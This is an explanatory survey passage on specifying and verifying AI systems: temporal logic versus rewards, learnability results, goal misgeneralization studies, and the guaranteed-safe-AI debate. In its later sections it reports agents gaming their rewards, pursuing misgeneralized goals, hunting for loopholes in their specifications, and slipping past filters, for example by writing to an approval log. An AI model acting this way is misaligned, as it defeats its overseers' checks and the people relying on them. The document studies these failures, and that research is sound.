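*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these limits. A query can now refer to several networks, or to the same network twice, and can constrain hidden layers. The bank could therefore check monotonicity directly by declaring two copies of the loan network, giving them applicants who differ only in income, and searching for a case in which the applicant with the higher income gets the lower score.

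A query in version 2.0 can still only test whether some input satisfies a set of constraints built from comparisons and arithmetic. It cannot express "for every input there is another such that…". It also cannot express probabilities, which Cordeiro and colleagues listed among the gaps in the first version, so the bank still has no direct way to write demographic parity.

### "Honest" and "harmless"

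Developers of chatbots commonly want them to be honest and harmless. Both words fit easily into formulas:

for all x: ¬Harmful(x, f(x))

for all x, p: Asserts(f(x), p) → Believes(f, p)

Here x is a conversation, f(x) is the chatbot's reply and p is any claim. Under the second formula, the chatbot asserts only what it believes. Logic gives exact meanings to "for all", "not" and "if-then", but Harmful, Asserts and Believes are as undefined as "pedestrian".

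Some narrower requirements need no such concepts. A program can check that every quotation in a reply appears word for word in the document that the chatbot cites, or that an agent never makes a payment without a recorded approval. Developers can also compare runs. If a yes-or-no question has a factual answer, the chatbot's answer should not depend on the political views that the user mentions:

for all q, u₁, u₂: f(q, u₁) = f(q, u₂)

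where q is the question and u₁ and u₂ are statements of the user's views. This hyperproperty captures one part of honesty, and nobody has to know the right answer to check it. A chatbot that gave every user the same false answer would also satisfy it.

For the remaining properties, developers usually need another learned classifier to represent the concept they can't define formally. The safeNLP benchmark in the 2025 competition is an example of verification in such cases. One of its two networks deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, which EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other deals with medical queries to which a chatbot might give harmful advice.

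The benchmark uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. For each sentence that the network should recognise, it also converts generated variants with the same meaning, including typing errors and rewordings, and takes the smallest box containing all the results in a space of 30 dimensions. The verifier has to prove that a network with about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the right label.

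Such a proof covers the generated variants and any other sentence that falls inside the box. But a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside, and some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also does not verify the language model that produced the numbers. The robot network only recognises a question, so proving it correct would not show that the chatbot answers truthfully.

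Replacing "harmful" with a classifier C changes what the formula means. If a developer blocks every reply that C flags, the statement "the chatbot never sends a reply that C flags" is true, and nobody has to verify the chatbot. But if C misses one harmful reply in a thousand and the chatbot drafts 10,000 harmful replies, about ten still reach users without violating the formula. The specification has become partly procedural, and it no longer includes a separate definition of harm that could show C to be wrong.

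### Specifying the whole system

Developers can sometimes avoid defining a concept by specifying the larger system instead. A pedestrian detector in a car exists to help prevent collisions, and it is much easier to say what a collision is. Seshia and colleagues give this formula for an automatic emergency braking system:

G (moving → dist(car, object) > Δ)

G means "always", and Δ is a minimum safe distance. If Δ is 2 metres, the car must stay more than 2 metres from every object whenever it is moving. The formula has no terms for images or pedestrians, so the car still satisfies it if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a litter bin but the car brakes in time. Seshia and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to the consequences of misclassifications, since some errors matter far more than others.

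This is a good reply to the claim that perception cannot be specified, but developers still have to represent what pedestrians look like. To prove anything about the car, they need a model of its surroundings, including how a scene becomes the image that the camera records. If the simulated pedestrians look unlike real ones, the proof may not apply on the road. Simulating pedestrians is still easier than defining them, because a simulator only has to generate realistic pedestrians and does not have to recognise every possible one.

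Developers may also want a requirement for the network alone, so that they can verify the car piece by piece. Seshia's group had already tried to derive one from the requirement on the whole vehicle. They obtained constraints on the network's inputs that showed where to look for failures, but these were not a specification of the network. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, developers would have to prove a property of the network, show that this property guarantees something about real objects, and then show that this guarantee is enough for the whole system.

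Small versions of this can already be posed. The cersyve benchmark in the 2025 competition covers nine control tasks, each with a state described by two to six numbers. It combines the controller, the system's dynamics and the safety constraints into a single network. The verifier must then prove, for every state within fixed bounds, that certified states meet the safety constraints and that a system starting in a certified state remains in certified states.

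The same approach could cover some kinds of harm by AI agents. A developer can require that an agent never deletes a file outside its own folder, because the computer keeps a record of deletions. But the harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice depends on what the patient believes and does next, and no instrument measures this the way a simulator measures the distance between a car and a pedestrian.

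## Which goals over time can be stated as rewards or logical formulas

Many goals for agents concern a whole stretch of time. For example, Seshia and colleagues' braking formula begins with "always", because a car that keeps its distance for most of a drive and then hits someone has failed. A designer can write such goals as rewards, as logical formulas, or in a form that combines the two. For each notation, there are goals it cannot express but another can. Some goals can be written very briefly, but there is no guarantee that an agent can learn them.

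### Discounted rewards

For a task with a last step, the agent's total is the plain sum of its rewards. Without a last step, that sum can grow without limit. Researchers therefore usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here R(s₀, a₀, s₁) is the reward for taking action a₀ in state s₀ and arriving in state s₁. It is called a Markov reward because it depends only on that transition, not on what came before. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 at the start, about 0.35 after ten steps and about 0.005 after fifty, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to a discounted total of 10. Because chance may affect the outcome, the agent tries to maximise its expected, or average, return.

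### Linear temporal logic

Computer scientists first used LTL to describe how systems should behave when they verify them. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explain how it works as an objective for a learning agent. The designer starts with basic statements, such as "up" or "goal", that are true or false at each step. Formulas combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four operators for time:

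- X a: a is true at the next step.
- G a: a is always true.
- F a: a is eventually true.
- a U b: a stays true until b becomes true, and b does become true.

In a grid where some squares are labeled "fire" and one is labeled "goal", the formula ¬fire U goal requires the agent to reach the goal without entering a fire square on the way.

A labelling function connects the formula to the environment. It takes a state and returns the basic statements that are true in it. For a simulated pole, it might return "up" whenever the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical. For a real robot, it might be a trained network that reads camera images. The same formula can be used in many environments, as long as each has its own labelling function.

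Given a formula and a labelling function, the agent's objective is to make the probability of satisfying the formula as high as possible.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a reward with a small memory. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define one as a tuple

(U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ)

U is a finite set of machine states, and the machine starts in u₀. The rule δᵤ determines the next machine state, given what has just happened in the environment. The rule δᵣ gives each machine state its own reward function. A machine with only one state is an ordinary Markov reward function.

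Suppose a delivery robot should stop at the depot before it goes to the customer. A reward machine starts in the state "not visited" and moves to "visited" when the robot reaches the depot. The robot gets a reward of 10 for arriving at the customer's door if the machine is in "visited", and 0 if it is in "not visited". A Markov reward would have to be the same in both cases, unless the robot's own state recorded the depot visit.

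### Four tasks in three notations

Yang and colleagues take three of their examples from classic control problems: balancing a pole on a moving cart, getting a car to a goal, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there. The table shows one natural way to write each of these tasks, and the block-stacking task, as rewards.

| Task | LTL formula | Markov reward | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
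| Keep the pole up | G up | 1 for each step with the pole up | 1 for each step until the first fall, then nothing |
| Get the car to the goal | F goal | 1 for each arrival at the goal | 1 for the first arrival, then nothing |
| Swing the pendulum up and keep it up | F G up | 1 for each step with the pendulum up | The same (one machine state) |
| Stack the red block on the blue one | F G (on ∧ ¬held) | 1 for each step with the red block on the blue one and the gripper open | A single payment for grasping, another for lifting, then 1 for each step with the stack standing |

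The condition ¬held requires the arm to let go of the block. The reward machine for stacking gives reward for each early stage only once, so the arm can't keep collecting reward by holding the block in the air.

The entries in a row are not exact translations of one another. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a pole stays up for 1,000 steps, then falls for good. It violates G up, but it has earned 99.996 of the 100 in discounted reward that it would earn by staying up forever. "Eventually always" is even harder to express as a reward, because no finite number of steps can show whether the pendulum satisfies it. After a million steps up, the pendulum may still fall, and after a million steps down it may still rise and stay up. The reward function therefore gives reward for each step the pendulum is up.

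### The reward hypothesis

According to Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, any goal amounts to maximising an expected total of rewards. Whether this is true depends partly on what the reward can be a function of. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviews several attempts to settle the question.

Abel and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they found a task that no Markov reward captures. One proof uses an "XOR" ranking, named after the logical operation "one or the other, but not both".

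For example, a robot paints two rooms, one after the other, and stops. It can paint each room white or blue, and the owner wants the rooms to differ. The robot's state records which room it is in, but not the colour it used before. Let w₁ and b₁ be the rewards for painting room 1 white or blue, and w₂ and b₂ the rewards for room 2, with any discount already applied.

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Return | What the owner thinks |
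|---|---|---|---|
| White | Blue | w₁ + b₂ | Good |
| Blue | White | b₁ + w₂ | Good |
| White | White | w₁ + w₂ | Bad |
| Blue | Blue | b₁ + b₂ | Bad |

If both good policies earned more than both bad ones, the two good returns would add up to more than the two bad returns. But both pairs add up to the same total, w₁ + b₁ + w₂ + b₂, so no choice of the four numbers gives the owner's ranking.

LTL can express the task as (white ∧ X blue) ∨ (blue ∧ X white). A reward machine can also express it, by remembering the first colour. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the robot's state left out necessary information, and that an ordinary Markov reward for room 2 would be enough if the state included the colour of room 1. This fix works for any reward machine, because a designer can treat the environment's state and the machine's state together as one larger state. However, the number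 of states can grow quickly. With twenty rooms whose colours all matter, there are more than a million combinations to remember.

Skalse and Abate (2023) showed that Markov rewards also miss some tasks of three other types:

- Multi-objective tasks involve several aims that may not trade off at a fixed rate. A hospital might want its robot to be as safe as possible and care about speed only when two policies are equally safe.
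- Risk-sensitive tasks depend on the spread of results as well as the average. An investor may prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100. If the money arrives in several payments, the value of the next one depends on how much has already come in, which a single transition does not record.
- Modal tasks concern what an agent could do. For example, a robot should always be able to get back to its charger, even if it never goes. A record of the robot's movements does not settle this, so the designer would need to know in advance which states allow a return.

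Researchers also disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Silver and colleagues (2021) argue that maximising a single reward is enough to drive most behaviour in natural and artificial intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues (2022) reply that developing and aligning artificial general intelligence requires several rewards.

### When the hypothesis holds

Other researchers have asked what preferences must be like for a reward to express them. They start from a 1944 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance. The theorem has four conditions. A person must be able to compare any two lotteries. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Small enough changes in the probabilities must not reverse a strict preference (continuity). If the person prefers A to B, mixing both with the same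 chance of some third outcome must not change that preference (independence). Preferences meet these conditions if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number so that the person ranks lotteries by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability.

If the outcomes are whole trajectories, the theorem gives one number for each trajectory but does not split that number into a sum of rewards for single transitions. To get such a sum, Bowling and colleagues (2022) add a condition on preferences about outcomes that stretch over time. Pitis (2019) and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) use slightly different versions of this condition. With the added condition, a Markov reward always exists, but its discount factor may have to vary between transitions instead of being the usual constant γ.

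The counterexamples differ in which condition they break. The room owner's preference meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, since giving 1 to trajectories with different colours and 0 to the others produces the right ranking. It breaks only the added condition about time, because the better colour for room 2 depends on what happened in room 1. The hospital's preference breaks continuity if no gain in speed can make up for even the smallest loss of safety. A company that wants at least a 50% chance of delivering on time breaks independence, because it prefers certain success to certain failure but is indifferent between a 40% chance of success and none.

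Subramani and colleagues leave open whether goals that break such conditions are reasonable. It would be odd to call the owner of the rooms irrational, so the hypothesis is false if designers must use the states they are given. If they may add any memory to the state, the owner is no longer a counterexample, and the remaining dispute is mostly about the original four conditions.

### Seventeen formalisms

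Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, or ways of writing an objective. Any objective ranks the policies that an agent could follow in an environment. They define the expressivity of a formalism X in an environment E as the set of all rankings that it can produce there, written Ord_X(E). X can express everything that Y can if

Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every finite environment E

They proved whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. They ranked all policies, rather than only identifying the best one, because training often fails to find it. For example, the arm that flipped its block learned a policy that was far from the best, and the ranking of mediocre policies affected what it learned.

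LTL can express sudden jumps that discounted rewards cannot. Suppose a policy drops a pole with a small probability at each step, and a fallen pole stays down. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

| Chance of dropping the pole at each step | Expected discounted return | Probability of satisfying G up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | 0 |
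| 0.001 | 91.0 | 0 |

Over an unlimited time, even a tiny chance of falling at each step makes a fall certain. Under LTL, the perfect policy therefore ranks above the other two, which are equally bad. No discounted reward, including one defined by a reward machine, can give this ranking, because a tiny change to a policy changes its return only slightly.

LTL is cruder in other respects. A formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so when chance plays no part, it can sort policies into at most two groups. It cannot rank three robots that deliver in one, two and three minutes from fastest to slowest, which a discounted Markov reward does easily.

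Another formalism, limit-average reward, uses the long-run average reward per step. It can express the jump in the table, because a pole that eventually falls has a long-run average of 0. But it ignores everything that happens only at the beginning, so a robot that breaks a vase on its first day and then works perfectly forever has the same average as one that never breaks anything.

A reward machine can combine memory with several levels of success and take account of early steps. For example, the owner of the two rooms might like different colours best, two blue rooms less, and two white rooms least. A reward machine that remembers the first colour can give each of these outcomes a different reward. Markov rewards have no memory of the first colour, LTL distinguishes only two levels of success, and a limit average ignores the painting because it ends after two steps.

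Two less familiar formalisms can also each express rankings that the others cannot. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on how the policy spreads its choices among actions, so it can favour unpredictable behaviour for its own sake. Outer nonlinear Markov rewards apply a function to the expected return, so they can express the company's wish for at least a 50% chance of success, with no credit for exceeding it.

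The most expressive formalisms in the comparison are hard to use. The one at the top is a list that ranks every policy. Another combines many separate rewards, and may need one for every possible transition to reach its full expressive power. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 rewards. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They proved the claims about expressivity, but the claim about optimisation is a judgment, since they did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise.

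Some of their results also rely on generous definitions. For example, they show that a Markov reward followed by a suitable function can express any scoring of trajectories. The proof chooses rewards that give every trajectory a different return, and the function then maps each return to that trajectory's score. Nobody would train an agent this way. The comparison also covers only policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

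The limits of Markov rewards can also apply to rewards learned from human judgments. Many such reward models score each transition. Even with perfect judgments, a model of this kind could not represent what the owner of the two rooms wants. A model that scores a finished piece of work as a whole does not have this limitation.

### From stating a goal to learning it

An agent usually doesn't know how its environment responds to its actions, and has to find out by trying them. Researchers therefore look for learning algorithms with a guarantee called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After a limited number of tries, the algorithm must produce a policy within ε of the best possible one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of tries may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's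 unknown probabilities.

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any trajectory determine whether it satisfies the formula. "The car reaches the goal within 100 steps" is finitary. F goal and G up are not, because a car that hasn't arrived after H steps may still arrive later, and a pole that is still up may fall.

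Their example uses two environments, each with three states: g, h and q. The agent starts in g and has two actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | Moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays in g | Moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays in g |
| Environment B | Moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays in g | Moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays in g |

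The goal is F h, and an agent that reaches q can never reach h. In environment A, choosing action 1 every time reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, because the agent has unlimited time. In environment B, action 2 does the same. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and it learns nothing until it sees a move out of g. The probability of seeing one in N tries is at most

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

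If p is 0.0001 and N is 1,000, this is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases the agent can only guess, and no way of guessing is right more than half the time in both environments. The agent therefore has at most about a 55% chance (9.5% plus half of 90.5%) of learning the right action in the environment where it does worse.

More tries help only if the designer knows p. Yang and colleagues derive the number needed:

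N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

To keep the failure probability δ to 0.1, the agent needs at least 16,094 tries when p is 0.0001, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of tries is enough for every environment. The safety goal G ¬q, "never reach q", has the same problem.

Discounted rewards avoid this difficulty because they give little weight to outcomes that take a long time. Suppose the agent earns 1 for moving to h and γ is 0.99. When p is 0.0001, the right action has an expected return of only about 0.0099, and the wrong action has 0. With a tolerance of 0.01, both are good enough, so the agent's guarantee holds even for a policy that may never reach h.

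Yang and colleagues also tested published learning algorithms on the two environments, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The algorithms learned, but they needed far more samples as p fell, so a designer who doesn't know p can't tell how long to train.

The theorem still allows several kinds of guarantee. One comes from setting a time limit, as Popov's group did by having each stacking attempt last 150 steps. The goal "the red block is on the blue one and the gripper is open at step 150" is finitary. Another comes from learning something about the environment beforehand. If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, 161 tries are enough in the example for a δ of 0.1. Some algorithms instead report how close to optimal they can prove their policy to be, though they may be unable to prove anything.

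### Translating formulas into rewards

A common approach is to turn a formula into rewards and then use an ordinary learning algorithm. This makes sense only if the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues studied when a translation can guarantee this without using the environment's probabilities.

For discounted rewards, the guarantee fails even for "eventually reach the goal", written F goal. The proof uses an environment with four states, in which the agent chooses between two routes. Suppose the short route reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it. The slow route leads to a waiting place, from which the agent has a 0.001 chance of reaching the goal at each step. The slow route is better under F goal because it succeeds with probability 1. But if the agent earns a reward of 1 for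 arriving and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the short route has an expected return of 0.9 and the slow route only about 0.09.

Raising γ to 0.99999 fixes this case, since it makes the slow route worth about 0.99. But if the chance at each step is one in ten million, the slow route's return falls to about 0.01 and the agent chooses wrongly again. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine works for all probabilities. Even rewards that depend on the entire history do not help.

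Limit-average rewards do better here. A machine that gives a reward of 1 for every step after the first arrival has a long-run average equal to the probability of reaching the goal. A similar machine works for "always". But no single machine of this kind works in every environment for "again and again, forever" (G F). Suppose a robot should keep returning to its charger. One policy returns rarely but never stops returning. Another stays at the charger with probability 0.99 and otherwise never gets there. The first policy is better under the formula because it always satisfies it, but the second earns a higher average from a machine that rewards time at the charger. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for one particular set of states and actions could avoid this problem.

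Translations can also be allowed to change the environment's states. Some of these are correct as long as a setting, such as the discount factor, is high enough. How high it has to be depends on the unknown probabilities, so users pick a large value and hope it is enough.

A deeper obstacle is that small errors in a model of the environment have little effect on discounted returns but can greatly change the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Suppose an agent believes that a path is perfectly safe, but each step actually carries a one-in-a-million chance of slipping. The error hardly affects the agent's expected discounted return, but if it walks the path forever, its probability of never slipping is 0 instead of 1. Alur and colleagues used this difference to show that no translation that works one environment step at a time can turn "always" into discounted rewards so that a nearly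 best policy for the rewards is also nearly best for the formula.

Some objectives between formulas and plain rewards have PAC-learning guarantees. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) calls an objective uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a horizon H such that trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within that tolerance. Discounted reward machines meet this condition. If γ is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, everything after step 459 adds less than 1 to a possible total of 100. The formula F goal fails the condition because two trajectories can agree for any number of steps before one reaches the goal and scores 1, while the other never reaches it and scores 0.

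Yang and colleagues proved that every uniformly continuous objective can be learned from a finite number of samples. If a computer can also calculate the objective to any desired accuracy, the computing time is finite too. Their proof treats every possible history of H steps as a separate state and gives the whole reward at the end. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are more than 10²⁶ histories after only 20 steps. The result guarantees that the number of samples is finite, not that it is practical. Uniform continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, although they conjecture that it covers most of the learnable objectives in the literature.

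The result also applies to several methods that approximate LTL with adjustable discounts. For any fixed discounts, the approximate objective is learnable. It matches the formula only when the discounts are close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment. A designer who wants a guarantee for the formula itself therefore still has to know more about the environment.

### How people state objectives

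Theorems about notation assume that the designer uses it correctly. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2025) tested whether people without AI expertise can. The study compared rewards with goal states, which list the facts that must be true at the end and are the simplest kind of declarative specification.

In the main experiment, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, they had to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour. They wrote goals by selecting facts from a list, and rewards by filling in a table with scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true.

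Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier to get right than rewards, but only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. Part of the gap comes from the marking, because a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong, while a reward that allowed behaviours besides the one in the video could still count as correct. But these rewards made up only 9% of the total, so rewards would still have been ahead without them.

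The most common mistake in the goals was to include facts that were true only along the way, although goals were meant to describe final results. For example, people selected "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the video ended with the suitcase on the floor, which made the goal impossible to achieve. When five other people saw versions of the videos that highlighted facts becoming false, 73% of their goals and 67% of their rewards were correct. In a third version, which covered only the suitcase task and let people score facts without choosing actions, both figures were 67%.

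People still preferred goals. In the main experiment, 87% found them easier to specify, and writing a reward took about 1.8 times as long as writing a goal. When another 15 people predicted behaviour from an objective, they were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, too small a difference to mean much.

Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The groups were small, and the tasks had only six or seven facts and did not involve chance. The study also did not test LTL or reward machines, either of which might suit what the participants were trying to write. In LTL, F (holding ∧ F delivered) requires the robot to hold the suitcase at some point and to deliver it then or later, so the objective can be met even if the robot is no longer holding the suitcase at the end.

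## Whether a stated property can be made to hold in a learned system

Suppose a company wants a purchasing agent that never makes a payment without a recorded approval. This declarative rule is easy to write in LTL, and a program can check the payment log for violations. But the agent is a trained network, and nobody can write a rule directly into its weights. The company can instead train the agent on the rule, check the trained agent against it, block actions that break it, or include it in the agent's instructions.

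### Four routes into a learned system

To train the agent on the rule, the company might subtract reward for every unapproved payment. The company can conclude from a high score only that the agent seldom broke the rule in the situations that came up in training. If none of those payments exceeded £1,000, the company can't tell from the score how the agent will treat an invoice for £1 million. The rule is declarative, but how the agent applies it depends on the training procedure, including someone's choice of situations.

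A check after training can give more assurance. A proof covers every input in its formula, but it applies only to the network as it was when the verifier ran. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks possible checks from 0 to 10. It places ad hoc tests at level 1 and automated searches for failures at levels 4 and 5, and counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 8, developers know how much of the space of possible inputs they have not yet covered, and above that they have a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. Developers of networks as large as language models currently have to rely on tests. If the agent fails a test, the company will probably retrain it until it passes, which makes the test part of the training objective.

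A filter checks each action before it takes effect, without changing the network. If the payment software refuses every payment that has no approval in the log, no unapproved payment goes out, whatever the agent has learned. For a rule like this one, a filter offers the strongest guarantee with the least effort, because it is ordinary software that people can verify by ordinary means. The guarantee fails if the agent can write to the approval log. For a rule such as "never give harmful advice", the filter is only as reliable as the trained classifier it uses to recognise harm. Blocking an action can also be dangerous. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so a filtered system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

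Written instructions do not by themselves guarantee that a model will follow them, because their effect depends on how training shaped the model's response to text. A model that reads its specification can search for loopholes in it. Developers can also train a model on scores for how well its outputs follow a written constitution, a method called Constitutional AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how language-model agents fail, notes that the experiments behind this method do not establish that it works on long tasks.

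### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The best-known evidence about training on a correct objective is a video game agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting its coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, with a reward of 10 for the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it, though it still got past enemies and obstacles competently.

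In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) examined such an agent's internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all.

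Running past the coin fails the specification, so it is not specification gaming. The reward function gives 10 for reaching the coin wherever the coin is, so the agent that runs past it gets nothing. The arm that flipped its block, by contrast, succeeded under the reward as written. The two problems also need different fixes. Popov's group had to change the reward. In CoinRun, no rewording of "the coin is worth 10" would have helped, but changing the levels did. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins.

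The reward function has a definite value on the new levels, so the agent is wrong there by that standard. One could argue that the specification was really the reward together with the training levels, and that running right satisfied it perfectly. That is a fair description of training, but the argument is stronger when the specification consists only of labelled examples, since the examples may not settle a new case.

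### When rare cases go unlearned

No training level in CoinRun distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", but an agent can learn the wrong goal even when some training situations do distinguish it from the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent from monsters but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this.

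Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a theorem about such cases. Their example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose that the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction α of the training mazes, and that returns run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the usual mazes and at most 1 in the others, so compared with the best possible mouse

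average loss in training ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α

Training never finds the exact best policy. If it accepts any policy within ε of the best, it can accept the corner-seeking mouse when α is no larger than ε, for example when α is 0.001 and ε is 0.002. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets after training, and each miss brings a loss of more than 0.5, the average loss is more than 0.45.

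More precise training would help here, but not when α is zero. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, a training process that could produce any capable agent optimising the first goal may produce one that pursues the second.

These results show what can happen, but not how often. To measure that, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned to find one object, and 96 went through a second stage of training, usually with a different object as the goal. The researchers then offered every agent choices between pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Although nothing in training determined these choices, a single score for each object predicted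 which of two the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change what the agent preferred at the end. In these small networks, at least, the final training objective did not determine the goal the agent ended up with.

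As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against an adversary that keeps choosing mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, instead of maximising the average over fixed training mazes. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They proved that a policy within ε of the best on this objective comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available mazes. A training objective can therefore come with a guarantee, provided that designers can generate the unusual situations, the reward is correct in them, and training finds such a policy. In their experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

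### The argument for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include several prominent AI researchers and specialists in verification, want guarantees that do not depend on what a system happened to learn. They consider testing inadequate for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Their alternative, "guaranteed safe AI", rests on an argument that can be set out as follows:

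1. People can write the safety property as a formal specification.
2. A world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, can connect those outputs to the property.
3. A verifier can establish that the actual system satisfies the specification according to the model.
4. Therefore the system is safe, at least up to a stated probability of failure.

### Writing the safety property

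Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "never give harmful advice" is hard to formalise, partly because people disagree about borderline cases. They also accept that an easily measured substitute for harm may stop tracking it once a system optimises against it. They suggest, among other things, formulas that use trained networks for some concepts, and conditions that are stricter than safety requires. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pursuing a higher score.

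Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification can address the threats that matter most. Misinformation is one of his examples. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a definition of misinformation based on false content would miss it.

Proponents reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what to optimise. That is true, but a guarantee requires a more accurate statement. A developer who only hopes to make a chatbot less harmful can use a rough measure of harm and correct it later, while a proof based on the same measure would still hold where the measure was wrong. The more convincing reply is to start with narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot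 make certain pathogens.

### Modelling the world

Much of the dispute is about the world model. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

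Dickson regards biology as much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A commenter on his post objected that the proposal was to check narrower questions about synthesis. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes both the broad and the narrow version. A machine can refuse sequences on a list of known pathogens without simulating a body, so Dickson's objection applies only to the broad version. However, the broad version is also the one that would protect people from unlisted pathogens.

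Proponents have a more general answer, which is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that satisfies the specification in the model for n steps then satisfies it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model has an independent 0.0001 chance of being wrong at each step, the chance that it is right at every step is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. At one step a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, which keeps the number of steps small. But no proof supplies the error rate. Someone has to estimate it from experience, which is a poor guide if the system creates new situations.

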